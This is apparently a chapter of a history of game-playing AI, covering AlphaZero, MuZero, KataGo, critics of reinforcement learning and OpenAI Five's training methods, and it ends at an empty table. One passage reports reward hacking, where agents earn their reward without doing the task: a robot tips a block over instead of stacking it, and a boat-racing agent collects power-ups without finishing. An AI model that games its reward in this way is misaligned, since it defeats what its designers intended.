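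The encoding of the moves mattered little. When DeepMind tried a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, training was slightly slower and the final strength was almost the same. But AlphaZero relied on the rules of the game in every one of its 800 simulations per move. The AlphaGo Zero paper says that its approach applies most directly to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players can see everything.

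### What MuZero removed and what it kept

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, name this reliance on known rules as the obstacle to using such methods in robotics, industrial control or digital assistants. Their program, MuZero, replaces the simulator inside the search with a learned model. The model has three parts, each a neural network:

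- The representation function h turns the current position, or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and gives the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

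When AlphaZero searches a knight move followed by a reply, the simulator supplies the exact board after each. MuZero instead encodes the real position as a hidden state with h, updates that state with g once for each move, and estimates the value of the last state with f. The hidden state only has to support correct predictions of rewards, values and good moves, so it need not resemble a chessboard and can leave out anything irrelevant to those predictions, such as the background in a video game.

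To train the model, MuZero picks a moment from a recorded game and feeds in the next five actions from the record. After each action, it compares the model's predictions with the recorded reward, the search's move probabilities at that point and the game's final result. For Atari games, which can last up to half an hour, it replaces the final result with the rewards from the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. The error passes back through all the steps and adjusts the three functions together. If the hidden state omits the capture of a knight, the model will sooner or later make a wrong prediction, and training will then correct the omission.

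The MuZero paper's abstract describes the system as playing "without any knowledge of the game rules", which is true of little except its look-ahead beyond the current position.

| What the program needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The position after each move in the search | Rules | Learned |
| Legal moves in the current position | Rules | Rules |
| Legal moves deeper in the search | Rules | Learned |
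| Recognising the end of a game in the search | Rules | Learned |
| Running and scoring the training games | Simulator | Simulator |
| Encoding of board and moves | Designed by people | Designed by people |
| Networks | One per game | One per game |

The fifth row matters most for the skeptics' case. MuZero learned how chess works from a huge number of games that a chess program ran and scored. Self-play used 1,000 TPUs for each board game. MuZero showed that a program can plan without a simulator once it has learned a model, but it still collected the experience for learning that model in a simulator. A robot that used MuZero's method would not need a perfect physics engine to plan its movements, but it would need experience to learn the model from, and physical trials are slow.

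MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it in Go with a smaller network. Its learned model worked as well as AlphaZero's perfect simulator in Go even in searches of 10 seconds, though DeepMind had trained it with searches of about 0.1 seconds.

DeepMind also ran MuZero on 57 Atari video games, where AlphaZero's method did not apply. Researchers scale the scores so that random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%. MuZero's median was 2,041%, against 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best method, which uses no look-ahead. The median does not show how low the weakest scores were, and MuZero scored below the human tester in six games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must get through a long series of steps before earning any points, it scored zero, while the tester scored 4,753. MuZero learns to predict rewards from experience, so it cannot learn to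 predict them in a game where it never earns any.

MuZero kept other limits. Its model assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and the paper does not cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

### How much look-ahead the programs needed

AlphaGo Zero used search both to choose moves during play and to produce training targets. MuZero's experiments separate these two uses. In Go, the program kept getting stronger with more search during play. In Atari, more search helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulations per move. A version that chose its actions from the policy network alone still played well.

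Search was more valuable for training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the search-based targets with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action without look-ahead, the program learned *Ms. Pac-Man* more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough for the program to learn effectively, though more simulations gave better results.

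Ruoss and colleagues (2024) later gave a more striking example of play without search in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They trained a chess network with 270 million parameters on 10 million games. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, without using tree search. Its rating was lower against other programs, possibly because they exploit weaknesses differently, though the pool of opponents also differed. The 2895 rating cannot be compared with Stockfish's 3652, which is on a different scale.

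This network, however, was trained on positions that Stockfish had annotated using look-ahead search, and learned to produce similar judgments in one step. BT4, a network from the Leela project, also learned with search, through AlphaZero's training method. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4 as grandmaster-level without search during play, though the paper's own test against a person, a 5–0 win over a player rated above 2100, is too easy to establish that level. These networks show that a program can do most of its searching in advance, but not whether it could reach the same strength without search at any stage.

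Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go program called QZero from random play, using a form of Q-learning and no search during training. They report that it played at a level comparable to AlphaGo's. If that result holds up, a program can learn to play very strong Go without search during training, though AlphaGo was much weaker than AlphaGo Zero, and QZero arrived about a decade later.

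### The falling cost

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, made a careful early attempt to reduce the computation that training required. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares his open-source program KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. ELF had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, after training that took about 74 GPU-years on 2,000 graphics processors. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on fewer than 30 processors of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years, about one-fiftieth of the computation. Wu puts AlphaZero's Go training at 41 TPU-years, but the 2018 paper reports 13 days on 5,000 chips, which is more than four times as much. The saving relative to DeepMind is therefore less certain than the saving relative to Facebook.

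One of Wu's improvements addresses an imbalance in AlphaZero's training data. The value output gets only one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games, while the policy output needs deep searches to improve on what it already suggests. KataGo therefore runs a full search of 600 positions on a random quarter of its moves and a quick search of 100 on the rest, and records only the full searches for training. This averages 225 positions per move, so a game takes less than half the computation it would with full searches throughout. Wu raised both limits later in training.

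Another improvement in KataGo is that the network predicts who will own each point of the board at the end of the game, as well as who will win. If a player loses by misjudging one corner, the result alone does not show which corner it was, but the final ownership of the points does. The network therefore needs fewer games to learn to correct such mistakes.

The ownership target is specific to Go, as are some of the input features that AlphaZero had discarded and Wu restored. He found that these features still improved learning significantly. Part of the saving in computation thus came from human knowledge of the game, which DeepMind had worked to remove, although Wu attributes much of the saving to changes that are not specific to Go. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which takes KataGo as its closest model, cautions that the best way to divide computation between more games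 and deeper searches may differ between Go and chess.

Cheaper training also led to more training. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later KataGo networks were trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as many as the 2019 version. At the lower end, Liu and Wang's QZero used seven GPUs for five months, and Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, rebuilt an AlphaGo-style program in 2026 for a few thousand dollars. The thousands of chips used in 2017 were therefore needed to reach strong Go first and quickly, but not to reach it later. Later developers also had published methods to follow and knew that the approach would work.

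KataGo reduced the computation needed for training much more than the number of games. It still played 4.2 million games, nearly as many as AlphaGo Zero in its three-day run. A person playing ten games a day would need more than a thousand years to play that many. For problems without a fast simulator, the number of games needed matters more than the cost of the hardware.

The Atari results give the clearest evidence of how much experience these systems needed. MuZero's main result used 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. A second version used 200 million frames, or about 39 days, and reached a median of 731% of the human score. It repeatedly searched old games again with its newest network to produce better training targets. EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, used only two hours of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports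 that it reached a median of 116% of the human score and a mean of 190% over 26 games. DQN, an influential earlier program, had needed 500 times as much play to reach a median of 96%.

EfficientZero did better than the human tester in 14 of the 26 games and worse in the other 12, so "human-level" describes its average, not every game. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) reports that BBF, a program that uses no tree search, performed similarly overall after the same two hours of play, so tree search was not the only way to learn from so little experience. At that point no program had reached human level in all 26 games without playing for far more than two hours.

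## The critics' argument that games are unlike the world, 2016–2018

While DeepMind was removing human games from its programs' training, several researchers argued that Go and chess themselves made the learning easy. A board game gives a program advantages it would not have in a kitchen or a hospital. Many of these critics built learning systems for a living. They disputed only what the results implied about harder problems.

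### The properties that make Go easy to learn

In The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* (2018), Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student at Stanford, listed the properties that make a task easy to learn. He called Go "the hardest easy problem" because it has all of them and is difficult only in its huge number of possible moves. The table below shows how AlphaZero's method uses the main properties on his list, and compares Go with a common warehouse job in which a robot picks objects out of a bin.

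| Property of Go | How the method uses it | A robot picking from a bin |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic: a move always has the same effect | The search needs only one branch per move | The same grip may hold once and slip the next time |
| Discrete: the moves form a list | The policy network gives each move a probability | Positions and forces vary continuously |
| Static: the board waits while the player thinks | The search can run hundreds of simulations before each move | Mostly true, unless the pile shifts |
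| Fully observable | The network can judge a position from what it sees | Objects hide one another, and a camera cannot see weight |
| Known rules | The program can work out the result of any move | Nobody has exact rules for how a pile will move |
| Episodic: a game ends and a new one starts | Every game produces a result to learn from | True of each pick, but someone has to refill the bin |
| Cheap to simulate | The program can play millions of games | Simulators only approximate contact, and real attempts take seconds |
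| Easy to score | The rules determine the winner | Fairly easy, since a scale can confirm the pick |

Kurenkov also calls Go "single-agent", an odd label for a two-player game. Having a second player helps, because it makes self-play possible. A robot picking objects from a bin has no opponent, so its engineers have to find another way to make the task harder as the robot improves.

The missing properties make this robot task harder more than they make it impossible, because engineers can work around some of them. They could divide the range of each joint into steps to get a list of moves, although seven joints with ten steps each already give ten million combinations. A robot that needs ten seconds per attempt would take about 19 months to make 4.9 million attempts, the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Twenty robots could do it in a month.

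Kurenkov soon had to revise part of his case. In *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI*, evidently the older version of the essay, he wrote that Dota 2 was far beyond what the field could do. By the time he wrote the version in The Gradient, OpenAI's bots had beaten a team of human players at a form of the game. He accepted that Dota 2 lacked many of the properties on his list, but noted that it was still easy to simulate and that the bots played through a software interface, so they did not have to see the screen or move a hand. Hidden information and real-time play were therefore weaker barriers than his list had suggested, while the importance of the simulator remained untested.

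### Simulators, goals and hidden information

In February 2018, Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* collected objections from several researchers. Chelsea Finn, a Berkeley doctoral student working on robot arms, said that all of these results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". In her experience, a simulator with basic physics could help a robot arm start learning, but it didn't capture the details of touching a surface, so a task such as screwing the cap on a bottle also required practice in the real world.

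A program without a simulator could learn a model of its surroundings and use it to plan. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, warned of a "huge difference" between a perfect model and a learned one, especially when reality is complex. One reason is that errors accumulate over a long plan. If a learned model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all of a 50-step sequence right only about 60% of the time.

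MuZero later weakened this objection for board games, but the rules were simple and it learned them in a simulator, so Bengio's warning about complex realities still applied.

Noam Brown, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that most strategic interactions outside games involve hidden information, and he felt that most of the field had neglected it. In Go, the best move depends only on the position, whereas in poker it also depends on how the player would have acted with other cards. Opponents soon learn to fold against a player who bets only with strong hands, so good play includes some bluffs. A search that treats each hand separately cannot work out how often to bluff.

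Brown and his adviser, Tuomas Sandholm, had already built a program that could handle this. In January 2017 their program, Libratus, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of two-player, no-limit Texas hold 'em. Computers could therefore play games with hidden information, but they needed other methods. Libratus relied on counterfactual regret minimisation, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a strategy towards the choices that would have done better. It did not use deep reinforcement learning or AlphaZero's kind of search.

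Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily and called games "a very, very unusual thing". He stressed how hard it can be to specify a goal. AlphaZero only had to win, whereas a self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and weigh risks to human life, and somebody has to decide how much each of these counts. His example of a badly chosen goal was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day. Its objective was to engage people, and by his account it learned that racist insults did this best. The example illustrates his point but is weak evidence for it, because Quanta Magazine gives no details of how Tay learned.

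### Slow learning and misleading rewards

Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, offered better evidence about goals. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), he wrote that whenever people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he expected this answer to be right at least 70% of the time.

One of his reasons was how much experience the programs needed. Rainbow, then among the best programs for Atari games, needed about 18 million frames per game, or 83 hours of play, to match the median human score. Most people pick up these games in a few minutes. Training simulated robots to run and jump over obstacles took more than 100 hours on 64 workers, probably one processor each.

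He also described how hard it was to write a reward that produced the intended behaviour. Popov and colleagues wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one. To encourage lifting, they based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. In a boat-racing game, a program could earn more points by collecting power-ups than by finishing the race. A team at Salesforce trained a program to maximise a standard automatic score for text summaries. It got the highest score, but its summaries were so poor that the team used a different model.

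Popov and colleagues could have rewarded the robot only for a finished stack. That reward is much harder to earn without doing the task, but a robot that moves at random may never stack two blocks and so would have nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress, at the risk that the robot will earn them without completing the task, as this one did by tipping a block.

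Self-play removes this dilemma in Go. Two copies of an untrained program are equally bad, but every game has a winner, so a reward for winning alone provides information from the first game. Winning is also what the designers want. Irpan lists self-play, a reward that a program cannot cheat, and nearly unlimited experience among the properties that make learning easier, though he says none is strictly required.

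Even a well-designed reward did not make training reliable. Irpan trained a program ten times on a very simple task, balancing a simulated pendulum, and changed only the random numbers between runs. Three runs failed. He quotes a remark by Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, that reinforcement learning "must be forced to work".

Where people did have a simulator, older methods often did better than reinforcement learning. Monte Carlo tree search, without any learning, could outscore the neural network DQN on Atari games if it could try out moves in the game's emulator. Irpan grants that this comparison is unfair, because DQN does no search. Still, it points to a problem for reinforcement learning at the time. Learning by trial and error took too long without a simulator, but having one also made planning a strong rival. AlphaGo was unusual in combining planning with learning and beating everything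 else, and Irpan liked it for being an "unambiguous win".

Irpan was describing the field as it stood in 2018, and he expected it to improve. The possible remedies he named included learning rewards from human ratings and using reinforcement learning only to fine-tune a system that had first learned some other way, as AlphaGo had from human games. Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised, and cited methods that learned from less experience or from people's preferences. EfficientZero, which learned from two hours of play per game, later supported his point about learning from less experience, though only inside a simulator.

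### How quickly people learn

Two years before Irpan's post, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared how quickly humans and machines learn the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, and scored less than 10% as well as a professional game tester who had practised for about two hours. An improved version reached 83% with the same amount of experience, but after two hours it was still close to random play.

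Two of the researchers then tried the game. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or beat the tester's average score within 20 minutes. The trial was informal, and both players knew what they hoped to find. But the machine needed hundreds of hours, so even a large error in the human time would leave a wide gap.

AlphaGo also learned inefficiently. Lake and colleagues estimate that it learned from at least 100 million games before it played Lee Sedol, who had probably played around 50,000 in his life. That is at least 2,000 games for each one of Lee's. François Chollet, a researcher at Google, later defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and AlphaGo would do badly on that measure.

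An obvious objection is that the human players already knew what ice and bears were and had played other video games. Lake and colleagues agree, and say that this prior knowledge is their point. They argue that people learn quickly because they bring models of objects, causes and other people's goals to a new task, so a machine that learns like a person needs to start with similar models.

The 924 hours therefore reflect DQN's lack of prior knowledge as well as its slow learning rule, and a program that had already learned many other tasks might need far fewer. In an early test of this idea, a program called Actor-Mimic first learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks. On new games, it then needed one or two million frames to reach scores that would otherwise have taken four or five million. Prior experience made it perhaps two to five times faster, while people learned hundreds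 of times faster than DQN.

Lake and colleagues also proposed tests of flexibility. A person who can play *Frostbite* can try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little. A good Go player can adapt to a larger board, a board with holes in it, or rules under which the first capture wins. They did not run these tests, but they expected AlphaGo to need reprogramming and retraining for many of the Go variants.

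DeepMind researchers, including co-founder Demis Hassabis, replied in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett et al., 2017). They accept that humanlike intelligence needs rich internal models and prior knowledge, but disagree about where these should come from. Researchers can write down a model of physics because physics is a mature science, but nobody has a comparable theory of Japanese cooking or ice skating. A system that learns its own models can work in such fields without a theory. They also point out that a hand-built model depends on its designer's years of experience, which the comparisons of training data leave out.

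Botvinick and colleagues argue that the amount of data that programs like DQN needed to learn was already falling. EfficientZero later confirmed this for Atari as a whole, but it learned each game separately, so it did not show the flexibility that Lake and colleagues had asked for.

### What people had built in

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero had started as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes cognition as a function of four things:

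cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a is the built-in algorithms, r the built-in ways of representing things, k the built-in knowledge and e experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be very small. Besides the rules and board structure that DeepMind had acknowledged, Marcus counts network layers that recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board and, above all, Monte Carlo tree search, which the program did not learn. (Marcus calls the AlphaGo family "AlphaStar", a name that DeepMind later gave to its StarCraft program.)

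Marcus contrasts this with DQN, which had no game rules or tree search and received only the pixels and the score. He suspects, without offering evidence, that DeepMind had tried DQN's approach on Go and failed. He also plausibly assumes that DQN could not play Go at the top level, and infers that AlphaGo owed some of its strength to what people had built in. In DeepMind's own ablations, search contributed heavily to playing strength, which supports his inference.

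He also predicted that a system that played both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either DQN or AlphaZero had. MuZero played both less than two years later, but whether his prediction held is hard to judge. MuZero kept tree search and added a learned model, so it had more general machinery than DQN, but it used less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero.

Some built-in components, such as the rules of Go, are useful only for Go, while others, such as tree search and pattern-recognising layers, help with many problems. Marcus disagreed with Botvinick and colleagues over how much to build in and how specific it should be. But they did not object to building in generic structure, and he did not want people to program every task by hand. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in 2019 that general methods which exploit computation work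 best in the long run.

### From narrow systems to narrow methods

No single critic made the whole case, but their points fit together into one argument:

1. The programs won in settings with a cheap simulator, a clear score and, in the board games, full information.
2. Their methods work well only in settings like these.
3. Most of the work that people do lacks such a setting, and nobody can supply one cheaply.
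4. General intelligence includes competence at most of that work.
5. The wins are therefore weak evidence that general intelligence is near.

The programs' builders would have accepted the critics' description of the settings. The claim that the methods need those settings is much less certain, and critics sometimes supported it with a fact about the systems the methods had produced. AlphaGo Zero's network could only play Go, for example, but its training method was not limited to Go, as AlphaZero soon showed.

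In *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI*, Kurenkov describes the program as narrow, but when he asks whether its techniques could go far beyond Go, he answers "Probably, yes", because deep learning and self-play are more general than hand-written chess rules. Marcus thinks success on Go, chess and shogi suggests that a method will work on other two-player games with full information and fixed rules, but he expects it to work less well the further a problem is from those cases. Measuring how quickly performance declines requires trials beyond the three board games, and in 2018 there were few. Irpan looked for practical uses of deep reinforcement learning and found two he was confident of, both at Google: cutting the power consumption of data centres and designing neural networks.

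Some valuable problems outside games already had the features that made games convenient, or could get them with some work. In neural network design, a computer can build and test each design and score it by its accuracy on new data. The program that searched for designs found excellent ones after trying only 12,800. In the data centres, engineers could predict energy efficiency with a neural network, which Irpan thought could have served as a simulator.

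Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, suggested to Quanta Magazine that dialogue systems might train by talking to themselves. He expected "self-play and other ways of consuming a very large amount of computing power" to matter more and more as specialised hardware became faster and easier to get. According to the article, engineers would also have an incentive to pose more problems as games, such as protein folding, where a program could try to beat its own best score.

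His forecast is a better reply to the claim of scarcity for some problems than for others. More computing power makes a simulator run faster, but it does not provide information about how a bottle cap feels or what makes a conversation good. Two chatbots can talk to each other without limit, but their conversation has no winner, so someone still has to supply the score, which was Domingos's point about goals.

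The strength of the conclusion depends on how surprising the wins were. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the field has found methods that will soon lead to general intelligence. If she believes that a win at Go was 90% likely in that case and 80% likely otherwise, because Go is convenient, the win should raise her estimate only to about 11%. If she believes it was only 30% likely otherwise, her estimate should rise to 25%. The critics' list of conveniences is a reason to choose 80% over 30%. It is not a reason to lower her estimate below 10%, since a win on an easy problem is not evidence that the method will fail on a hard one.

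## OpenAI Five and self-play in Dota 2, 2017–2019

Dota 2 lacks several properties on Kurenkov's list. It hides information and runs in real time. Heroes move through continuous space, and a game takes about 20,000 decisions.

Dota 2 still has other features that make training easier. Every game has a winner, a new game can start at once, and the program can play against copies of itself. There is also a simulator, though it is slow. OpenAI (2018), in the post that introduced the system, says that the game's logic takes milliseconds to run for each frame, compared with nanoseconds for a chess or Go engine. OpenAI compensated by running its training games on 80,000 to 172,800 processors. During training, the simulator paused the game until the program had chosen an action, which made real-time play easier to learn.

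### What the network receives and chooses

OpenAI Five acts every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. At each step the network receives about 16,000 numbers, including the position, health and speed of up to 189 units. When an enemy hero moves out of sight, the input repeats the last observation of that hero and adds the time since then.

The network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one step to the next, so earlier observations can affect later choices. An LSTM (long short-term memory) holds this state and contains 84% of the network's 159 million parameters. Five copies of the network with identical parameters each control one of the five heroes, and an extra input to each copy indicates which one.

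Each copy first selects a basic action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell. It then selects details such as a target unit or a spot on a 9 × 9 grid. Berner and colleagues counted between 8,000 and 80,000 available combinations per step, depending on the hero. The network assigns probabilities to these options, and the program samples one without using tree search.

OpenAI did use look-ahead before each game, when the teams take turns picking heroes. The network could estimate the chance of winning from the line-ups alone, so OpenAI did this for all 4.9 million possible match-ups of its 17 heroes. A separate program then searched through the remaining picks, assuming that the opponents would choose the heroes worst for OpenAI Five.

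### Proximal policy optimisation

AlphaGo's self-play rule made every move of a won game more likely. In Dota 2, the game's result would be a very weak signal, because it would be the only feedback on 20,000 decisions by each of five heroes. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which its researchers had published in 2017. PPO evaluates an action mainly by what happens soon afterwards, and it limits how much one batch of games can change the policy.

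To judge an action, PPO needs a prediction of how much reward the hero will still collect, which the network provides as a second output, the value. The advantage A of an action is the reward over the next stretch of play, plus the value at the end of that stretch, minus the value at the start. Suppose the network predicts 2.0 before a hero attacks. The hero earns 0.5 over the next few seconds, after which the network predicts 1.9. Then A = 0.5 + 1.9 − 2.0 = 0.4, so the attack went better than expected. (The full method combines stretches of different lengths and gives later rewards less weight.)

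PPO then compares the action's probability under the network in training with its probability under the version that played the game:

r = p_new(a|s) / p_old(a|s)

It adjusts the parameters to increase

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.2 with 1.2.

If the attack had a probability of 0.10, raising it to 0.12 makes r = 1.2 and the expression 0.48. Raising it to 0.15 leaves the expression at 0.48, so going beyond 0.12 has no benefit until new games arrive. If A had been −0.4, lowering the probability below 0.08 would have had no benefit. Without these limits, a few lucky or unlucky games could ruin a policy that had taken months to train.

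PPO also needs a setting for how far ahead rewards count. Berner and colleagues define the horizon as

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the 0.133 seconds between steps and γ is the factor by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. OpenAI raised it from one minute to 14 over the course of training. In a separate test, a skilled version won more often after further training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes.

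This result surprised OpenAI, which had expected games this long to require new ideas such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, where one part of a system sets goals for another. In its post on the win over OG, OpenAI (2019) says the fundamental improvement it needed was scale. The writer gwern called the 2018 system "incredibly simple" and listed what it did without, including tree search, a model of the environment and imitation of people. He also thought its use of training experience looked horrible.

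OpenAI's experiments support that last criticism. Training slowed significantly when the data came from a network about eight versions old, a delay of only a few minutes. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Unlike MuZero's second version, OpenAI Five gained little from reusing old games, so it needed a constant supply of new ones. By April 2019 it had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2.

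### Choosing opponents in self-play

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. A program that plays only against its latest version may learn to beat one style and forget how to beat others, just as someone whose opponent always plays rock would learn to play only paper. Each older version had a score that determined how often it appeared as an opponent. The score dropped when the current version won, so older versions that were harder to beat appeared more often.

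Self-play did not automatically prepare the program for human opponents. In March 2017 an early version beat scripted bots but faltered against humans. OpenAI then randomly varied the health, speed and starting level of units during training, and the program began to beat people.

Random variation also helped the program discover useful actions. Roshan, a powerful monster on the map, kills weak heroes easily, so an untrained program soon starts avoiding it and never learns the value of killing it. OpenAI set Roshan's health at random between zero and full, so that even a weak team could sometimes kill it.

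### What people supplied

People left fewer decisions to the network in OpenAI Five than in AlphaZero.

| Part of the game | What OpenAI supplied or removed |
|---|---|
| Reading the screen | Game data in place of pixels |
| Heroes | 17 of the 117 |
| Items | No items that let a player control several units at once |
| Purchases | A script with a fixed order for each hero |
| Improving abilities | A fixed schedule for each hero |
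| Courier, which delivers purchases | A script |
| Choice of items to keep in reserve | A simple rule |
| Rewards | 21 rewards and penalties, including the one for winning |

OpenAI used game data because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed for training. The scripts were mostly left over from early in the project. Berner and colleagues believe that the program could eventually have played better without them, but OpenAI stopped replacing scripts once the program had beaten the champions. Human games played almost no part in training, and OpenAI used them only to choose realistic items when it varied the scripted purchases.

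The rewards are a clear example of human knowledge built into the system. OpenAI's team wrote them at the start of the project from their own experience as players. A hero earns 0.006 for each unit of gold and 0.002 for each point of experience, and loses 1 for dying. Killing an enemy hero carries a penalty of 0.6, because the gold and experience from a kill would otherwise make it too attractive.

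Suppose a hero kills an enemy 20 minutes into a game and gains 300 gold and 400 experience. Leaving out the smaller rewards for changes in health and mana (the resource that powers spells), the calculation is as follows:

1. The hero's own reward is 300 × 0.006 + 400 × 0.002 − 0.6 = 2.0. Its four teammates get 0.
2. The enemy who died gets −1, so the average for the enemy team is −0.2. Each hero's reward is reduced by the other team's average, which gives 2.2 for the killer and 0.2 for each teammate. This step makes the rewards of the two teams add up to zero.
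3. Heroes become much more powerful as a game goes on and would collect most of their reward near the end. To correct for this, OpenAI multiplies every reward except the one for the final result by 0.6^(t/10), where t is the time in minutes. Here the factor is 0.36, which leaves 0.792 for the killer and 0.072 for each teammate.
4. A setting called team spirit, τ, determines how much the heroes share. Each receives (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average, which is 0.216 here. With τ = 0.3, the killer gets about 0.62 and each teammate about 0.12. With τ = 1, all five get 0.216.

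Winning the game gives each hero a reward of 5, about 23 times as much as this kill does at full team spirit (τ = 1). OpenAI started with a low τ so that each hero could learn from its own actions, and raised it to 1 over the course of training.

OpenAI tested whether the program needed the hand-made rewards by running a small experiment in which the only reward was for winning or losing. The program learned much more slowly but reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. TrueSkill is a rating scale similar to Elo, on which random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. OpenAI's scripted bot scored about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. The program could therefore learn to play fairly well without the hand-made rewards. Nobody has tested whether a program could reach champion level without them.

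The shaped reward was also an imperfect substitute for winning. A team member investigating a failed change found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero let the network win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, which may be why training had not produced the improvement.

### Would it have learned the other heroes?

Berner and colleagues trained small versions with different numbers of heroes and compared their early progress. Training with 80 heroes was about 20% slower than with 17. They infer that a full run with 80 heroes might need about 20% more training to reach a similar level, but caution that the slowdown could worsen later.

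OpenAI's attempt to add heroes to the main system supports that caution. According to OpenAI, it trained the system with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, and play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players. Their play was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG, so OpenAI went back to the smaller pool. It had not found out why progress was slow, but possible reasons included a network that was too small and too little training time for the new heroes. The limit of 17 heroes may therefore have reflected more than unfinished engineering.

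### Surgery and Rerun

Valve, which makes Dota 2, changes the game often, and OpenAI kept changing the network and its inputs. Either kind of change would normally have meant retraining from scratch. To avoid this, OpenAI developed methods, which it called surgery, for carrying a trained network over to a changed game or a larger network.

The simplest case is a new input. OpenAI once added three numbers that gave the time until certain creatures and bonuses would appear. If a layer of the old network computes Wx from its inputs x, the enlarged layer computes

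Wx + 0 × x′ = Wx

where x′ stands for the new inputs. Because their weights start at zero, the new network plays exactly as the old one did, and training then changes the weights if the inputs are useful.

When OpenAI doubled the size of the LSTM, it gave the new connections small random values, because the added units would have stayed identical to one another if they had all started at zero. It introduced new actions gradually, beginning with a small share of the training games. Earlier, it had switched control of the "buyback" action (paying to revive a dead hero) from a script to the network all at once. The network used the action worse than the script had, and the rest of its strategy began to adapt to those mistakes.

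In ten months, OpenAI performed more than 20 successful "surgeries", which adapted the trained program to changes in the game or its own network without restarting training. It moved the program to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG. This was a limited form of transfer. Skill at one version of the game made the next much quicker to learn, but most of the heroes, rules and goals stayed the same.

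After the match, OpenAI trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch using the final version of the game and the network. Rerun took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five, and won over 98% of its games against the original. The final design therefore needed far less compute than OpenAI Five used. However, OpenAI could not have started with Rerun, because it worked out that design over the first ten months. Surgery also seems to have limited the original program's skill, since it levelled off below Rerun.

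Both figures count only the computation used to update the network, which accounted for about 30% of the project's hardware spending. Running the games and running the network during them each accounted for about another 30%.

Rerun's training was also sensitive to a single item, Divine Rapier, which is powerful but falls to the ground when its owner dies, so an enemy can pick it up. With the item available, Rerun's skill started to fall, and it improved again only when OpenAI banned the item. The first program had not had this problem, possibly because OpenAI had added the item later in training, after the heroes had learned to share all their rewards.

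### From one-on-one to the world champions

OpenAI began with a simpler contest in which each side controls one hero. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced that its bot had beaten Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, on stage at The International, the game's main annual tournament. In the days before, the bot had beaten two other leading players, Arteezy 10–0 and Sumail 6–0.

The bot was much easier to beat with strange tactics. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), visitors to the tournament played over 1,000 games against it and found three kinds of winning tactic. In one, the player got dozens of the bot's computer-controlled soldiers to chase him around the map until the bot's undefended tower fell. The professional player Pajkatt had already won a game by buying an unusual item early. OpenAI added that purchase to the training games, but recognised that the five-player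 game would need a program that could handle unfamiliar situations.

The five-player system started playing people in 2018.

| Date | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
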